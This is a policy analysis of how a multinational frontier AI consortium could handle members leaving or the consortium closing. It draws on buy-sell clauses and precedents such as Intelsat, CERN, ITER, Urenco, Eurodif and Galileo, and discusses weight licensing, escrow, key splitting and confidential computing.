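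*Drag-along* and *tag-along* rights apply when a large member sells. With a drag-along right, A can make the small members sell to the same buyer on the same terms, so that the buyer gets the whole business. With a tag-along right, the small members can insist on joining A's sale instead of being left with a new majority owner they did not choose. JD Supra's *Texas Business Court’s Primexx Decision and Contracted-Down Duties* describes how the controlling partner in an energy company used a drag-along right to make the minority sell to Callon Petroleum in 2021. Two of the minority partners sued, alleging that the price was too low and the notice late. In a frontier AI consortium, the buyer's identity might worry small members more than the price, so the founders could limit drag-along sales to a list of approved buyers.

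States in a treaty body have no shares to trade, but they can copy the put option by requiring the remaining members to pay a departing member an amount set by an agreed method.

### A knows more, and the others lack cash

In Cramton and colleagues' model, knowing what the business is worth to one member doesn't help predict what it is worth to another. Members of an AI consortium would value it differently partly because they have different plans for the AI model, but much of the value would be common to all of them. If the latest training run has gone badly, the consortium is worth less to every member, and A's staff will know first.

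Making A name the price works well only if the others might actually buy. If B bought A's shares, it would own a model that runs in A's data centre, with A's staff and under A's law. B may well prefer to sell at almost any price, and if A knows this, A can name a low one. Brooks and colleagues extended their model to partners with different abilities and found that the stronger, better-informed partner used the clause to get more out of the weaker one. B's threat to buy would be believable only if A promised in advance to keep the data centre running for a new owner for a year or two.

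Lack of cash has a similar effect. Suppose the consortium is worth $10 billion, but A names a value of $4 billion. B could then buy A's 52%, worth $5.2 billion, for $2.08 billion. If B cannot raise the money in time, it has to sell its own $1.6 billion share for $640 million. B, C and D could protect themselves with a right to buy jointly, a longer deadline or payment in instalments. Some companies specialise in short-term finance for partners in this position.

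In *Partnership Dissolution with Cash-Constrained Agents*, Pommey (2020) calculates how much cash members need to dissolve a partnership efficiently. Four equal owners of an asset worth up to $1 million, with uniformly distributed valuations, need $800,000 each. If the asset were a consortium worth up to $10 billion, each owner would need $8 billion, several times EFAI's starting budget.

Pommey also finds that members with less cash should start with larger shares. A poor member is already willing to take part, because the procedure cannot charge it much and might still give it the business. Moving shares to it from a richer member reduces the compensation the richer one needs to take part. Founders usually do the opposite, giving the largest share to whoever pays the most. They could instead give poorer members shares in return for land, electricity or researchers, though the richer members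 might reasonably object to paying for shares they do not get.

### A government can refuse the buyer

The theory assumes that any member can buy the others out, but governments often bar some members from doing so. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, already held 14% of a chip factory in Newport, Wales, when it bought the rest in 2021. In November 2022 the British government ordered it to sell at least 86% on national security grounds, despite its earlier stake.

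If A's government would refuse to let B own a frontier lab, B's right to buy is worthless, and A can name a low price without risk. The problem is worse if A is a state, since it would both name the price and decide whether B may buy. Even an approval can come too late, because an American review of a foreign purchase can take 105 days, while the Texas clause allowed 90 days between the other owner's answer and completing the sale.

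The founders could ask the relevant governments for approval in advance, but few governments would promise today to accept a buyer in ten years. A more practical clause would let a blocked member name another buyer that the host accepts, and would set a minimum price by appraisal if the member cannot find one. B would still lose its access to the model, but A could not profit from its own government's refusal.

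### When it is dangerous to lose the sale

States that fear each other's AI would still care who owns the business after selling their shares, but the standard theory assumes that sellers do not. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies sales that harm those who do not get the item. Its motivating example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles, but they feared that other countries might get them. Both gave Ukraine money or debt relief as it disarmed.

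In their model, a buyer pays partly for what it gains and partly to keep the item from others. Suppose the example consortium closes and owns the only copy of a powerful AI model. Three rival states each stand to gain $3 billion from owning it and to lose $2 billion if a rival gets it. The consortium can sell it to one of them for nearly $5 billion, but it can earn nearly $6 billion by keeping it and charging each state almost $2 billion not to sell. Each will pay if it believes that the consortium would otherwise sell to a rival. Not selling is also better overall, because a sale would bring the buyer $3 billion and cost the other two a total of $4 billion.

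This depends on the seller knowing how much harm each buyer would do. Jehiel and colleagues find that if only the buyers know, a revenue-maximising seller may sell when it should not. The danger a bidder poses to others gives it no reason to bid more or less, so the seller cannot infer that danger from the bid. The most reckless bidder could therefore win an auction for a frontier model. Jehiel and colleagues also assume that only one buyer can have the item, which would not be true of model weights if the seller kept a copy.

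The same fear changes the outcome of an ordinary buy-sell clause. For simplicity, suppose A and D each own half. D values the whole business at 0.4, but it thinks A would deploy dangerous models as sole owner, causing D harm it puts at 0.3. D will then buy at any price below 0.7 for the whole business, because it would suffer that harm if it sold. If A knows this, it can name a price of 0.69. D then pays 0.345 for A's half and gains only 0.055 overall, compared with the 0.2 its own half was worth while it could veto A's plans. If D cannot raise the money, it has to sell and accept whatever A deploys.

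A can do this at any time if a disagreement about safety counts as a deadlock. D's veto then lasts only until A sends a notice, so D should insist that the agreement exclude such disagreements from the buy-sell clause.

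## How have states left or closed jointly owned technical projects?

States in a joint project rarely hold shares they can sell to one another, so their treaties need other rules for leaving or closing the project. States have tried such rules in six projects: the Intelsat satellites, the physics laboratory CERN, the fusion reactor ITER, the uranium enrichment companies Urenco and Eurodif, and the satellite navigation system Galileo.

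### Intelsat's promise to renegotiate

In August 1964 the United States and several mostly European allies agreed to build the first global system of communications satellites. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each member a quota that determined its share of the costs, the satellites and the votes. Comsat, a private company that represented the United States and managed the system, had 61%. Later members could take up to 17% between them, which would shrink the original members' quotas in proportion, so the American quota could not fall below 50.6%. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the starting figure as 60.1%, but that would have let the American quota fall to just under half.

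Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so the United States needed some European support. But after 60 days of disagreement over a budget, a major contract or a launch for the first satellites, the additional requirement fell to 8.5 points, exactly what those three held. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. An AI consortium could use the same falling threshold for its training budget, though 60 days is long compared with the time between model releases.

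The allies accepted American control in return for a promise of new terms. The members had to receive a report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of it. They aimed to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970, but the interim treaty would apply until the new terms took effect, however long that took. This ensured that the satellites always had an owner and a set of rules, but it also gave the United States, which preferred the interim terms, a reason to stall. According to Forethought, it did try to prolong them. MacAskill's draft for an AI version of Intelsat leaves open what would apply if new terms were delayed.

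The Intelsat conference opened in February 1969, but the permanent agreements took effect only in February 1973, three years late. They would have lapsed under their own terms if they had not taken effect within another eight days. The allies still got much of what they wanted. The agreements capped the American vote at 40% and, after a transition, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself.

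Members that refused to join the new Intelsat treaty could not stay under the old one, because the new treaty ended it. Intelsat had to buy them out and, if they disputed the amount, set the money aside until the dispute was settled. Only the United States could have blocked the change alone, because the new treaty required members with two-thirds of the quotas and the other members together held less than half.

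### What Intelsat paid a departing member

The 1964 Intelsat treaty let a state leave on three months' notice. The state had to pay what it already owed and a sum towards contracts signed before its notice. If the two sides could not agree on that sum within three months, Intelsat's governing committee set it. The treaty provided no refund, so a departing member could recover its investment only by transferring its share to another state with the committee's approval.

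The permanent agreements, published as INTELSAT (1971), kept the short notice period but added a payment to the departing member. A member that gave notice lost its votes at once and took on no new debts, but it normally still had to help pay for commitments Intelsat had already authorised. It received its percentage of Intelsat's net book value, which was roughly the original cost of the assets minus depreciation and debts. Intelsat could spread this payment over the period in which the other members got their capital back, with interest on the balance, so a departure could not drain Intelsat's cash. That is the main danger of the put options that companies use.

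This formula worked well enough for satellites, which cost a known amount and wear out on a fairly predictable schedule, but it could be far off for AI. Suppose the example consortium bought chips for $8 billion, has written off half of that and owes $1 billion. Its net book value is $3 billion, so B would get $480 million for its 16%. Accountants often treat research as a running cost, so the model may not appear in the accounts. If a buyer would pay $10 billion for the whole consortium, B's share is worth $1.6 billion. B could also get too much if a new generation of chips had made the old ones nearly worthless while the accounts still showed them at half price.

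Every year, Intelsat used the same valuation to adjust members' shares to their use of the satellites. Members that used the system more paid in, and those that used it less got money back. A member that lost interest could reduce its share to 0.05% without leaving. If it left, it could still use the satellites, because Intelsat had to charge all customers the same rates for the same type of use. Members could also build their own satellites after consulting Intelsat, which could only make recommendations.

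These rules removed most of the need for members to use the exit clause. MacAskill's version would bring back some of that need, because members would promise not to train very large models outside the project without its approval. A member that disliked the shared model would then have to put up with it or leave.

### How Intelsat became a company

*Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, explains why Intelsat's members abandoned the treaty model. By the 1990s Intelsat was competing with private satellite companies and undersea cables. Its rivals complained that it paid little tax and had immunity from lawsuits. Its own managers found that decisions among governments took too long.

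The United States began encouraging private rivals to Intelsat in the mid-1980s, while it was still Intelsat's largest member. In 2000 it passed the ORBIT Act, which made Intelsat's access to the American market depend on how it privatised. Comsat, the American shareholder, owned only 21.8% by the time Intelsat privatised, but the US government could still press the other members through its licensing authority. The European Commission warned that it might start a trade dispute if the United States used the law against European interests, but no dispute arose.

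All 144 member governments approved Intelsat's privatization in November 2000, according to SpaceDaily's *Intelsat Privatization Plan Formally Approved* (2000). On 18 July 2001, Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets and debts to a company in Bermuda, and its owners received shares in proportion to their investments. A group of private investors bought the company for about $3 billion in January 2005. The sale turned those shares into cash, so the members ended their joint ownership without dividing the satellites.

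It was harder to preserve Intelsat's public duties, such as serving poor countries that depended on it. The members kept a small treaty body, ITSO, to hold the company to them. But ITSO gets its funding from Intelsat, which went through bankruptcy between 2020 and 2022. ITSO's *DG Contribution on Updates to the Recommendations from the Working Group* (2025) mentions debts from that period and bills that Intelsat might refuse to pay. It recommends a multi-year funding deal with SES, the Luxembourg company that bought Intelsat in 2025. It also recommends preparing arguments that a bankruptcy court should never let the operator drop the agreement containing its public duties.

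That agreement depends on the company's willingness and ability to honour it. American regulators also attached conditions to the company's licences and confirmed that SES would have to respect both the agreement and the conditions. If an AI consortium became a company, its promises on safety or on cheap access for poorer states would be better protected if they were also licence conditions, backed by a watchdog with its own funding.

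### CERN: leaving, closing and not renewing

CERN's members run particle accelerators near Geneva. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, and bars it from military work. Because anyone can read the papers, the members never had to decide what a departing state could keep.

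No member could leave CERN in its first seven years. Since then, according to Lawreader's text of the *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*, withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which a state gives notice. The notice period is between one and two years, depending on the month, so the laboratory has at least one full budget year to adjust. Members can also leave a single research programme and stay in the rest, as long as they take part in at least one basic programme.

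Yugoslavia announced its withdrawal from CERN in 1961, the year the initial seven-year period ended, and Spain followed in 1968. Both had trouble affording their contributions. Spain rejoined in 1983. The withdrawal article does not provide for any payment to a departing state or settle that state's share of long-term costs such as pensions. CERN (2012) later published a paper on departing members' obligations, and its staff association wrote another in 2023 about pensions and health insurance.

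If a CERN programme ends with money left over, the members still taking part share it in proportion to everything they have paid into it. They split any deficit according to their contributions for the current year. CERN itself would have to close if it had fewer than five members, and any surplus from closing it would also go only to the remaining members.

This rule would be harsh on a member that left just before the end. Suppose A, B, C and D have paid $10 billion into their consortium in proportion to their shares, and B leaves. The others close it a year later with $2.1 billion left over. A gets $1.3 billion and C and D get $400 million each, while B, which paid as much as C, gets nothing. B would have received about $336 million if it had stayed. The rule discourages members from rushing to leave, but gives the others a small reason to wait until B has gone before they vote to close.

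Russia was never a full member of CERN and worked with it under a cooperation agreement that renewed every five years unless one side gave six months' notice. CERN suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 but left the agreement in force. In December 2023, CERN (2023) announced that it would not renew the agreement, and cooperation ended on 30 November 2024. *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (World Nuclear News, 2024) reports that Russia's foreign ministry called the decision politically motivated. But CERN did not have to prove a breach or win a lawsuit, because the agreement had expired.

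Russia's slow exit from CERN left time to limit the damage. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 scientists from Russian institutes found new employers in Europe or the United States and could stay at CERN. For a year, those who returned to Russia would still appear as authors on papers, and about 100 doctoral students would keep access to data. CERN and its partners had to cover 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs, plus 50 million francs' worth of equipment that Russia had planned to supply. They could afford this because CERN's annual budget is well over a billion francs.

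Critics thought CERN's break with Russia was incomplete because CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research near Moscow, which is formally an international organisation. According to public records cited by Physics Today, nearly 80% of the institute's budget and 93% of its employees come from Russia. CERN allowed no new joint projects with the institute, but existing work continued. An AI consortium could prevent this by applying its exit terms to every body that the departing member controls or mostly funds.

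### ITER: a host that may not leave

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Under their 2006 agreement, no member could give notice of withdrawal during its first ten years in force, which ended in October 2017. Any member except the EU, which hosts the project, may now give notice, and its withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year.

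Leaving saves a member very little while construction continues, because it still owes its full contribution to the building costs. If it leaves once the reactor is operating, it also owes its share of the cost of decommissioning, which means dismantling the plant and dealing with the radioactive parts. The American share is 13%, or roughly €69 million on the original estimate of about €530 million. A departing member keeps the rights it has already acquired, including licences to use the project's inventions in publicly funded fusion research.

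ITER's rule that the host cannot withdraw addresses a weakness of the example consortium, where A could leave and keep the data centre. Such a rule would make A's departure a clear breach of the agreement, although it could not keep the machines running if A stopped cooperating. The EU, as ITER's host, also has the most to lose if the project fails, because it pays about 45% of the construction costs and the other members pay about 9% each.

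No member of ITER, the international fusion reactor project, has used its withdrawal clause. The United States left during an earlier design phase in 1999, before any binding agreement to build. The other members redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much, and the United States returned in 2003. In 2016, when some senators wanted to cut off funding again, the US Department of Energy recommended staying for the time being.

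Russia remained a member of ITER after 2022, but its participation in CERN ended. ITER's members contribute mostly by building parts of the reactor, and in November 2022 a ship left St Petersburg with a 200-tonne magnet that Russia had made for it. If Russia had left before delivering the magnet, the other members would have had to build a replacement and wait years for it. How much the remaining members depend on a partner may matter more than what the exit clause allows.

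The agreement's end date also no longer fits the project. The agreement runs for 35 years, until 2042, and reserves the last five for shutting the reactor down. Under the schedule announced in 2024, experiments with the full fusion fuel begin only in 2039, two years after the shutdown is due to start. The members can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but only unanimously, so each could ask for something in return for its consent.

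### Urenco: owners who could not sell

Urenco is the closest of these projects to frontier AI in terms of danger, because its centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded it under the Treaty of Almelo in 1970. The British and Dutch governments each own a third, and the German energy companies E.ON and RWE share the rest. A committee of the three governments supervises Urenco and must agree unanimously on matters such as who may receive the technology.

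The unanimity rule gave each government a veto, but it also made the partners wary of depending on each other. In the late 1970s the Dutch parliament held up deliveries to Brazil because it wanted stronger guarantees against military use, and Britain and West Germany considered supplying Brazil without the Dutch. No government left the project, but West Germany went ahead with a plant at Gronau, on its own side of the border, partly to depend less on the Dutch one.

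The owners later found it hard to sell their shares. E.ON and RWE wanted to sell as Germany gave up nuclear power, and in 2013 the British government announced that it would sell its one-third share too. Any buyer would have needed the approval of all three governments, and the Dutch worried about losing control over the spread of the technology. The plans ended without a sale. For B, C and D, the right to sell a share would be worth little if each of the other members could reject any buyer.

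Urenco also lets others use its technology without learning how it works. France bought half of the subsidiary that makes the centrifuges and runs centrifuges in its own enrichment plant. It had to accept the treaty's rules, and the centrifuges arrive as "black boxes" whose design the plant's operator cannot see. A consortium could similarly treat a former member as a customer that can use a model but never holds its weights.

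The largest known leak came from a subcontractor's employee, not a departing member. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had access to secret centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s. He took what he had learned to Pakistan and used it in the country's nuclear weapons programme. The treaty bound three governments to secrecy, but they could not use it to recover the designs once he had taken them.

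### Eurodif: a partner that changed governments

France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden set up Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium at a plant in southern France. Sweden soon dropped out, and Iran took over a 10% interest through a company it owned jointly with France. Iran also acquired a right to a tenth of the plant's output and lent $1 billion towards construction.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled its uranium purchases and wanted France to repay its loan. Eurodif demanded compensation for the cancelled contracts and began arbitration. It also asked French courts to freeze the money France owed Iran. In 1984 France's highest civil court held that a state's immunity need not protect property tied to the business deal in dispute. Iran later asked for its uranium after all, but France refused to deliver it.

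France and Iran reached a final settlement over Eurodif in 1991. France paid Iran a total of about $1.6 billion, and Iran kept its indirect stake but received no enriched uranium. American consumer prices had risen to about two and a half times their mid-1970s level, so the repayment was clearly worth less than the original loan. Eurodif had a good claim for its losses because Iran had broken its contracts. Iran also had a good claim to repayment of its loan, but it had to wait twelve years because its partners held the money.

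If C lends the example consortium $1 billion for A's data centre, pays in advance for computing time and owns 16%, a single dispute could freeze the loan, the computing time and the stake. C could ask for the loan to be repaid on a fixed schedule whatever happens to its membership. A would instead want the right to deduct C's unpaid bills from the loan. As a compromise, A could hold back only the disputed amount, which would sit in a neutral account until an arbitrator decides who gets it.

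### Galileo: paying for a signal and losing it

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, sends one signal that anyone can use and an encrypted one for governments, armed forces and emergency services. Britain contributed about £1.2 billion, and British companies built important parts of the satellites. EU rules from 2011, which Britain helped make, let a country outside the EU use the encrypted signal only under special agreements and bar it from the most sensitive work.

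Britain gave notice under Article 50 of the EU treaty in March 2017. The article sets a two-year period for withdrawal, but several extensions delayed Britain's exit until January 2020. In the meantime, the European Commission decided to move a back-up security centre for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, from England to Spain, and British companies lost access to the secure contracts. The EU was willing to discuss letting Britain use Galileo's encrypted signal. But Britain would have had no part in designing it or checking its security, and in 2018 the government decided it could not rely on such a system for defence. It spent more than £60 million studying a British alternative, which it expected to cost several billion pounds, and cancelled the project in 2020.

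When Britain left the EU, the withdrawal agreement included no refund for the Galileo satellites, though British ministers had talked of asking for one. The agreement did return, in twelve yearly instalments, the €3.5 billion that Britain had paid into the European Investment Bank. Britain got this money back because each member state had its own capital in the bank, whereas the EU owned Galileo and paid for it from the common budget.

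The EU had a reasonable case, because an encrypted signal is only as secure as the governments that hold its keys, and Britain would no longer be subject to EU courts. But the rules had treated access to the signal as a benefit of membership, regardless of who had paid for it or built it. B, C and D could be in the same position if their agreement grants access to the model only to "members". Before they pay for the first chip, they could instead negotiate a right to buy access for some years after leaving.

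### How far do these projects resemble shared AI?

In all these projects, as in an AI consortium, the partners had to sink large sums into equipment long before it was useful, often on one partner's territory. Urenco and Galileo also involve knowledge or access that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

But satellites and accelerators cannot be copied quickly. Spain did not take a working accelerator with it when it left CERN, whereas a member that left an AI consortium with a copy of the model weights would have the main product. Satellites and accelerators also last for decades, so a seven- or ten-year ban on leaving covers only the early part of their lives. An AI model may be out of date within a year, so a ten-year ban would tie members to many generations of models they had not seen when they joined. Spain and Yugoslavia left to save money, and nobody had reason to fear them afterwards,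 but a state might leave an AI consortium to compete with it.

Forethought nevertheless argues that Intelsat is a promising model. The United States and its allies signed a treaty only two years after the American law that started the project, and the system covered the globe five years later. The United States kept control of the early decisions, but its allies had enough votes to have influence. Forethought accepts that AI is much more important militarily, but suggests that a small group of close allies could manage this. It also sees a benefit in the United States' dependence on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories for AI. This should give allies a better bargaining position than they had in Intelsat, because the United States did not need their technology to build satellites.

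The main objection to using Intelsat as a model for AI concerns timing. The United States accepted weaker terms later because it cared most about the early choices, such as the type of satellite, and because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. If the leader in AI expects its lead to grow, it has no reason to make that trade, and the other members can rely much less on its promise to renegotiate. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up influence in that case, and that its allies' hold over the chip supply could end once it has enough chips. Intelsat's members also hired outside companies to build satellites, and armed forces ran separate systems for secret communications, whereas an AI consortium could not easily keep the military uses of a general model out of the shared project.

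Intelsat is a good precedent for clauses on money, changes in members' shares and conversion from a treaty organization to a company. It offers little help with a departing member that could become dangerous, because its members were free to build rival satellites. Urenco's controls on technology and Galileo's rules on access are closer precedents for that problem, and neither project let a partner leave with everything it wanted.

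### The exit terms compared

| Project | Notice period | What the departing member is paid | What it still owes | What it may keep using |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | 3 months | Nothing, unless it transfers its share to another state | Unpaid bills and a sum for contracts already signed | No express rule |
| Intelsat, 1971 | 3 months | Its share of net book value, over time and with interest | Its share of commitments already authorised | The satellites, at the same rates as members |
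| CERN, member states | 1 to 2 years, after the first seven years | No payment provided | Contributions until it leaves; pensions unclear | Published results |
| CERN, Russia's agreement | 6 months before the end of each five-year term | Nothing | No further contributions | Published results; for some people, data or authorship for a year |
| ITER | 1 to 2 years, after the first ten years; the host may not leave | Nothing | Its full construction share, plus decommissioning if the reactor is operating | Rights already acquired, including research licences |
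| Urenco | No fixed period for selling shares, but the governments must approve the buyer | The sale price | Secrecy | Enriched uranium, as an ordinary customer |
| Eurodif, Iran | None; Iran cancelled its contracts | About $1.6 billion for its loan, by 1991 | Compensation for cancelled contracts, until the settlement | Its indirect stake, but no uranium |
| Galileo, Britain | 2 years, extended to almost 3 | Nothing for the satellites | Its share of earlier EU budget commitments | The open signal only |

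## What may a departing member keep of the shared models?

The founders of an AI consortium can let a departing member take a full copy of the weights, keep a licence to the version that existed on its exit date, keep using the model through an interface without holding any weights, or take money and no model. Countries have faced limits on access to other shared technologies. Britain lost a satellite signal it had helped pay for, and France runs Urenco's centrifuges without seeing how they work.

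### Four outcomes for the weights

What B may keep affects how much it wants to leave. Suppose B pays $160 million a year, its 16% share of a $1 billion budget, and the consortium's newest model is always worth $300 million a year to it. B then gains $140 million by staying another year. If B can leave with a full copy of today's model, it does better to go if that model will still be worth $200 million next year, but to stay if it will be worth only $100 million. Fast progress can therefore hold a consortium together even when members may take copies, and a slowdown can break it up.

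A full copy suits B best, because B can change the model or sell access to it without asking anyone. But C and D will want the same right. Each member then has a reason to help pay for a large training run, take the result and leave before the next bill, and A could end up paying for everything. More copies also give thieves more targets. If each of four sites has an independent 2% chance of a theft in any year, the chance of at least one theft that year is nearly 8%.

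A licence to the version that exists on the exit date is narrower. B keeps a copy but may use it only for its own purposes, and gets nothing that the others develop later. The founders have to define that version exactly. The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, does this in a licence for its STATE virtual cell model. The licence covers the model as it was available online on the date the licence took effect. B would also need the software that runs the model and the filters that screen its answers. Microsoft has a much broader licence, which runs through 2032 and includes models that OpenAI has not built yet.

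A frozen licence gives a member time to replace the services it has built on the model. It gives members less reason to leave than a full copy would, because they cannot sell access to the model. It is hardly more secure than a full copy, since B's disks hold the same file. If the consortium later discovers a trick that defeats the safeguards, it can repair its own version, but B's stays vulnerable unless the licence requires A to send repairs and B to install them.

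With an interface, B sends questions to the consortium's data centre and receives answers. A, C and D gain a paying customer, keep control of the weights, and can filter dangerous requests or cut B off. B depends on A for the price, speed and quality of the service, and A may be able to read what B's ministries or engineers ask. If a former member could use the newest model for less than $160 million a year, B, C and D would all rather be customers than owners.

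B can reduce its dependence by negotiating a transition. Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals*, a law firm's advice to companies that buy AI services, recommends a defined transition period with support at agreed rates. It suggests customers ask what they would need to switch suppliers within 90 to 180 days. A customer that cannot take the model may still be able to take its prompts, its test results and the data it supplied for training. These would help B move to another model.

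If B takes only money, only A, C and D keep the model. B then needs more than $140 million for each year of membership it gives up, so it will not leave over a small grievance. This is the safest outcome for the weights if B never held them, but it may not be the safest overall, because B leaves with cash, experienced engineers and a strong reason to build a rival. A government that wants secure access to AI may also refuse to join on these terms.

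For a model that could do serious harm, giving the departing member interface access for a fixed period is probably the best compromise. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, refusing the member a copy protects very little, and a frozen licence is simpler.

### The Shared AI License Foundation

Some AI developers already share patent rights through a group that members can join and leave. In April 2026 Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft launched the Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, to reduce patent disputes over foundation models, the general models on which companies build products. Block and Figma joined as members, and eBay and TD Bank Group became board observers. Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, counts nine members in all and puts the fee at $25,000 a year. Each member lets the others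 use its patents on foundation models and their supporting software, but not its patents on hardware or user applications.

CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) describes the licence as worldwide and royalty-free. Members cannot transfer it or grant sublicences, so a departing company could not sell its rights to an outsider. Neither SAIL's launch statement nor CMS's summary mentions what happens to the licences when a member leaves. SAIL's manager told Scherer that SAIL was modelled on the Open Invention Network, a much larger group that shares patents on Linux software. That makes the network the closest guide, though SAIL's own exit terms may differ.

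The Open Invention Network's *OIN 2.0 License Agreement* lets a member limit its participation on 30 days' written notice. Its licence to the network's own patents then covers only products and services that it had already made and marketed. Its own patents stay licensed to the companies already in the network, but not to companies that join later. It must also share patents that it obtains during the following year, although it immediately loses access to the other members' new patents. These terms stop a company from joining, benefiting from everyone's patents and then leaving to sue. If it does sue another member for using Linux, its licence to the network's patents ends that day.

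The 2026 version is stricter for newly covered software. A member receives licences from the others only while it is in good standing, and organisations with revenue above $10 million must pay an annual fee to keep the arrangement active.

Similar terms would matter a lot in SAIL because, by Scherer's figures, IBM owns about 60% of the patents that qualify for sharing and Microsoft about 32%. If IBM left and all its licences ended, the other members would lose access to most of the patents they had joined to use. Under the older Linux rule, existing members would keep their licences to IBM's current patents, and only newcomers would go without them.

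A consortium could copy the rule that departing members keep their existing rights but get no new ones. But a patent licence is essentially a promise not to sue, and the invention is already public, so a former member has nothing to hand back. B, however, would still have the weights after its licence to them ended. SAIL also covers only patents, as CMS points out, whereas the most valuable parts of a frontier model are usually trade secrets.

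### Why nobody can prove deletion

At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. B could delete every copy in its data centre and still keep one on such a card.

Engineers can prove that a particular machine is empty by filling its whole memory with random data and having it send the data back. If it returns all the data, it had no room for anything else. But they can test only the machines that B discloses.

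Commercial contracts rely on promises instead. Morgan Lewis recommends that an AI provider delete its remaining copies of a customer's data, including backups and subcontractors' copies where feasible, and certify this in writing. A similar certificate for weights would make it easier to punish an official who signed it falsely, though it would not reveal the lie. The clause should also name compressed versions and models that B has adapted from the original, or B could truthfully certify that it had deleted the original while keeping the others.

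The consortium can watch the weights more easily while B still has them. If B keeps them only on audited machines that can send out no more than one megabyte a second, copying out a terabyte takes nearly 12 days, which gives inspectors time to notice. The consortium can also train each member's copy to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. If a stolen model turns up online, the consortium can use that answer to identify whose copy it was, unless the thief has retrained the model enough to remove the mark. Neither method proves that B has deleted anything, but both make cheating riskier.

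### What an escrow agent can do

Software companies have long used escrow to protect customers against a supplier's failure. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which gives it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy.

Escrow could make B's interface access more reliable. A would deposit the exit-date version of the model with an escrow agent, who would release it to B if A cut off the service without good cause. Before accepting the deposit, the agent should run the model and compare its answers with those of the live version to check that the file isn't damaged or outdated. The agent could also hold the weights during a dispute so that neither side could change them.

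The agent cannot know whether B has kept a secret copy. The agent also becomes another target for thieves, and its host government may order it to hand over the file. B would need a data centre to run the model, which may no longer be useful by the time B has arranged one. The members can reduce the risk of theft or seizure by depositing only an encrypted file and keeping the key themselves, but they then have to decide who holds it.

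### Splitting a key among four members

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret so that a chosen number of holders can recover it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. A key for encrypting weights is a large random number, so the members can split the key instead of the much larger weights file.

The example consortium could require three of its four members to recover the key, the same number that must support a major decision. The method works because it takes three points to determine a parabola. To keep the numbers small, this example uses 6 as the key and counts on a 17-hour clock, so 17 becomes 0 and 18 becomes 1.

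1. A computer picks two random numbers, say 4 and 3, and forms the curve f(x) = 6 + 4x + 3x². At x = 0 its value is the key.
2. It gives each member one point. A gets f(1) = 13. B gets f(2) = 26, which is 9 on the clock. C gets f(3) = 45, or 11, and D gets f(4) = 70, or 2.
3. It erases the key and the curve.
4. To recover the key, A, B and C calculate 3 × 13 − 3 × 9 + 11 = 23, which is 6 on the clock. B, C and D can do it without A: 6 × 9 − 8 × 11 + 3 × 2 = −28, and adding 17 twice gives 6 again.

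If only A and B cooperate, they can put 13 and 9 into the formula and find that the key equals 12 plus C's number. But C's number could be anything from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different key, so A and B know no more about the key than someone who has none of the numbers. A real key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try.

When B leaves, the threshold stays at three. A, C and D must then all agree to unlock the model, so each gains a veto. They can avoid this by recovering the old key, encrypting the weights with a new one, and splitting the new key so that any two of them can use it. B's old number is then useless unless two other members have kept their old numbers and somebody has kept the old encrypted file.

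MacAskill's proposal for Forethought applies the same idea to nine founding states. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the states, or six, would have to agree to unlock the model, "if technically feasible". The United States would have a majority of the votes but would still need five other founders to unlock the model, while the other eight could unlock it without the United States. If four founders left and took their parts with them, the remaining five could not unlock the model, so an agreement like this needs a rule for replacing the parts before a departure takes effect.

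### The machine that runs the model

Splitting the key protects a stored model, but a machine normally has to decrypt the weights to run them. Whoever controls that machine may be able to copy them. In the example, A controls the machine. A also trained the model and may have had a complete copy before anyone split the key.

Confidential computing is an attempt to solve this with hardware. The chip decrypts data only inside a protected area and signs a report identifying the software it is running. B, C and D could program their computers to release their parts of the key only after receiving a report that names the software they had approved. A would supply the building and the electricity but could not read the weights through ordinary means.

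Protecting a model while it runs slows it only modestly. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that Nvidia's H100 chips processed 4–8% less text in the same time with protection on, with a smaller loss for larger jobs. Training is harder to protect because thousands of chips constantly exchange data. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin system would protect a whole rack of 72 GPUs, including the links between them, though a frontier training run needs many racks.

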